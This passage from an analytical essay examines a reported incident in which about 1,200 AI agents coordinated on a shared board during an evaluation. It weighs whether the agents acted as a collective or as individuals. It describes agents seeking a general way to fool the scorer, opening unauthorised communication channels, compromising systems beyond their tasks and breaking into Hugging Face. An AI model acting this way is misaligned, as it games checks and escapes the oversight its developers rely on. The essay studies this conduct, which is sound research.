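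The formula with *w* set to zero fits less well. Purely self-interested agents would have concentrated on their own tasks and let others do the risky or generally useful work. METR noticed no such free-riding, although agents did prefer work that also helped them. It found a few explicit trades, but agents usually shared discoveries without asking for anything back. Most agents therefore seem to have had some disposition to help, whether or not it counts as altruism.

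Pressure and promises mattered too. One agent agreed to an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. After another agent told it to honour its commitment, the first agent reasoned that fairness required it to go ahead, though METR is not certain that it did. This exchange resembles the joint commitment that Gilbert requires for a group intention, so it is some of the best evidence of one in the incident. But it is evidence only about the agents that made the agreement, not about all 1,200.

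To separate these explanations, researchers could make the same request to copies of the model with different chances of passing. They could also vary whether the agent had made a promise, and whether the message mentioned "the collective" or only other programs running the same test. If only the chance of passing mattered, the cost–benefit rule would be enough to explain the behavior. If the word "collective" made agents volunteer when they had much more to lose, the idea of a group would be part of the explanation.

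Even then, it would be an idea in each agent's reasoning, and such an idea can be far from the facts. The first agent on the board concluded that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously and were a collective, apparently without fully realising that its own message had inspired them. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* argues that we should pay attention when models describe themselves this way, because the word "swarm" is associated with stupid or destructive behaviour as well as with collective intelligence. That is a reason to study how the word affects each model that uses it, which doesn't require the swarm to have attitudes.

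It may be too quick to dismiss the agents' language. A club exists partly because people regard themselves as its members, so 1,200 agents that thought of themselves as a collective may have helped to make themselves one. I think this could be true of some of the teams on the board. But a group needs more than this to have beliefs of its own. List's striking workers know that they are on strike together, and he still doesn't count them as a group agent.

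A report should therefore keep the phrase "the collective" when describing an agent's reasons. A claim that the group actually benefited needs separate evidence. The agents learned some things from these experiments, but they were looking for a general way to fool the scorer and never found one during the period METR studied.

### Copies, impossible tasks and a few coordinators

The individual-level rules discussed so far explain the incident as a whole better when they are combined. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, which objects to headlines about "rogue AI", notes that about 95% of the agents came from one internal model. Hundreds of copies that do the same thing in similar situations may appear to have reached an agreement when they only share the same dispositions.

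Their situations were similar as well. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. That makes an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. So anyone who knew an agent's task and budget could have guessed fairly well whether it would take part, without knowing anything about the board's culture.

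Training is another part of the explanation. OpenAI trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI says it normally keeps agents isolated but allows them to delegate work and communicate in some samples. According to its technical report, in rare cases agents learned during training to use improvised channels when the official one was switched off, and training then reinforced this behaviour. Over one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

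An accidental experiment supports this part of the account. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software store that agents had been using for an earlier board, and says this erased all the messages. Agents in the new runs could not read the earlier messages, but they set up two new boards within about a day. If the erasure was complete, no group had survived to rebuild them. More likely, the new agents had the same learned tendencies and found another opportunity to act on them.

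An agent's set-up can also strongly affect what it does. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product could reduce agents' tendency to compromise systems outside their task to less than 1% of the baseline. Dooms's criticism points to causes like this. An account of what the swarm wanted could easily omit that OpenAI had given agents impossible tasks, a shared place to write, and few of its usual safeguards.

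But copies of one model with similar tasks should behave alike, and these agents had different roles. The individualist can explain much of this difference by naming coordinators. The organiser sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July, about 5% by 11 July, and roughly 10% over the periods when it was active. METR calls these estimates uncertain. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the organiser. With so small a sample, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

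In some cases, naming the organiser clearly explains events better than naming the board. One line of experiments on the scorer faded after the morning of 9 July and resumed when the organiser assigned new agents to it. But even while the organiser was active, about 90% of assignments came from other agents, so Axios's picture of a boss at the top of a hierarchy is too simple. Other coordinators became more important once the attack began.

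METR's AI analysts identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack. All eleven had stopped by early on 12 July, and activity then fell. The loss of these coordinators could explain the fall, but many ordinary agents also stopped at the same time, and the attack had not produced the clues about the scorer that agents wanted, so either of these could explain it too. A better way to learn how much coordinators mattered would be to compare projects that lost their coordinator on other days with similar projects that kept theirs.

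Copies, tasks, training and coordinators together explain a lot, and most of the information about them is already on record. But this explanation relies on messages between agents to show why participation rose when it did and why a particular agent took a particular job. An individualist can include those messages if they accept relations between agents, but not if they want to explain everything by the model and its tasks.

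Holists may still have a case for one attitude, the aim of finding a general way to fool the scorer. It lasted for days while agents came and went, the organiser's share of the assignments fell, and the work moved from one approach to another. That looks like an aim, but it is harder to say whose aim it was. OpenAI says the "collective" completed its objectives. That could be true of getting into Hugging Face, but METR says the agents did not achieve their goal of finding a general way past the scorer. Neither organisation's report gives a rule for deciding which objectives belonged to the collective.

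The individualist can explain the persistence by saying that each agent with an impossible task had its own reason to fool the scorer and would have kept trying for as long as it ran. An investigator could test this with the existing log by looking at agents on the board whose tasks were solvable. If they mostly worked on their own tasks, the common aim was probably just an aim that many agents held individually. If they neglected their solvable tasks to work on the general project, their own need to cheat can't explain it, and the investigator would then have to find out whether they were following the board's aim or would have helped anyone who asked.

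*When Models Identify as a Swarm* leaves open whether understanding such groups will require ideas from swarm intelligence, economics, sociology or something else. For this incident, the solvable tasks would be a good place to start, because researchers can study them without the withdrawn model.
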